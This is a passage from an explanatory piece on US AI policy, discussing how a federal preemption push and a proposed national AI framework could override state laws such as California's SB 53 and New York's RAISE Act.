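The federal government could also lower the minimum that states have set. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one. In July 2026 the administration's national policy framework for AI was still a proposal, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy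 Framework for AI 2026* (2026). A single national standard would be simpler for companies, and a strict one would protect people in every state. But if Congress passed a weak one that overrode state laws, California could no longer enforce SB 53, and New York could not use its new power to ask for more.
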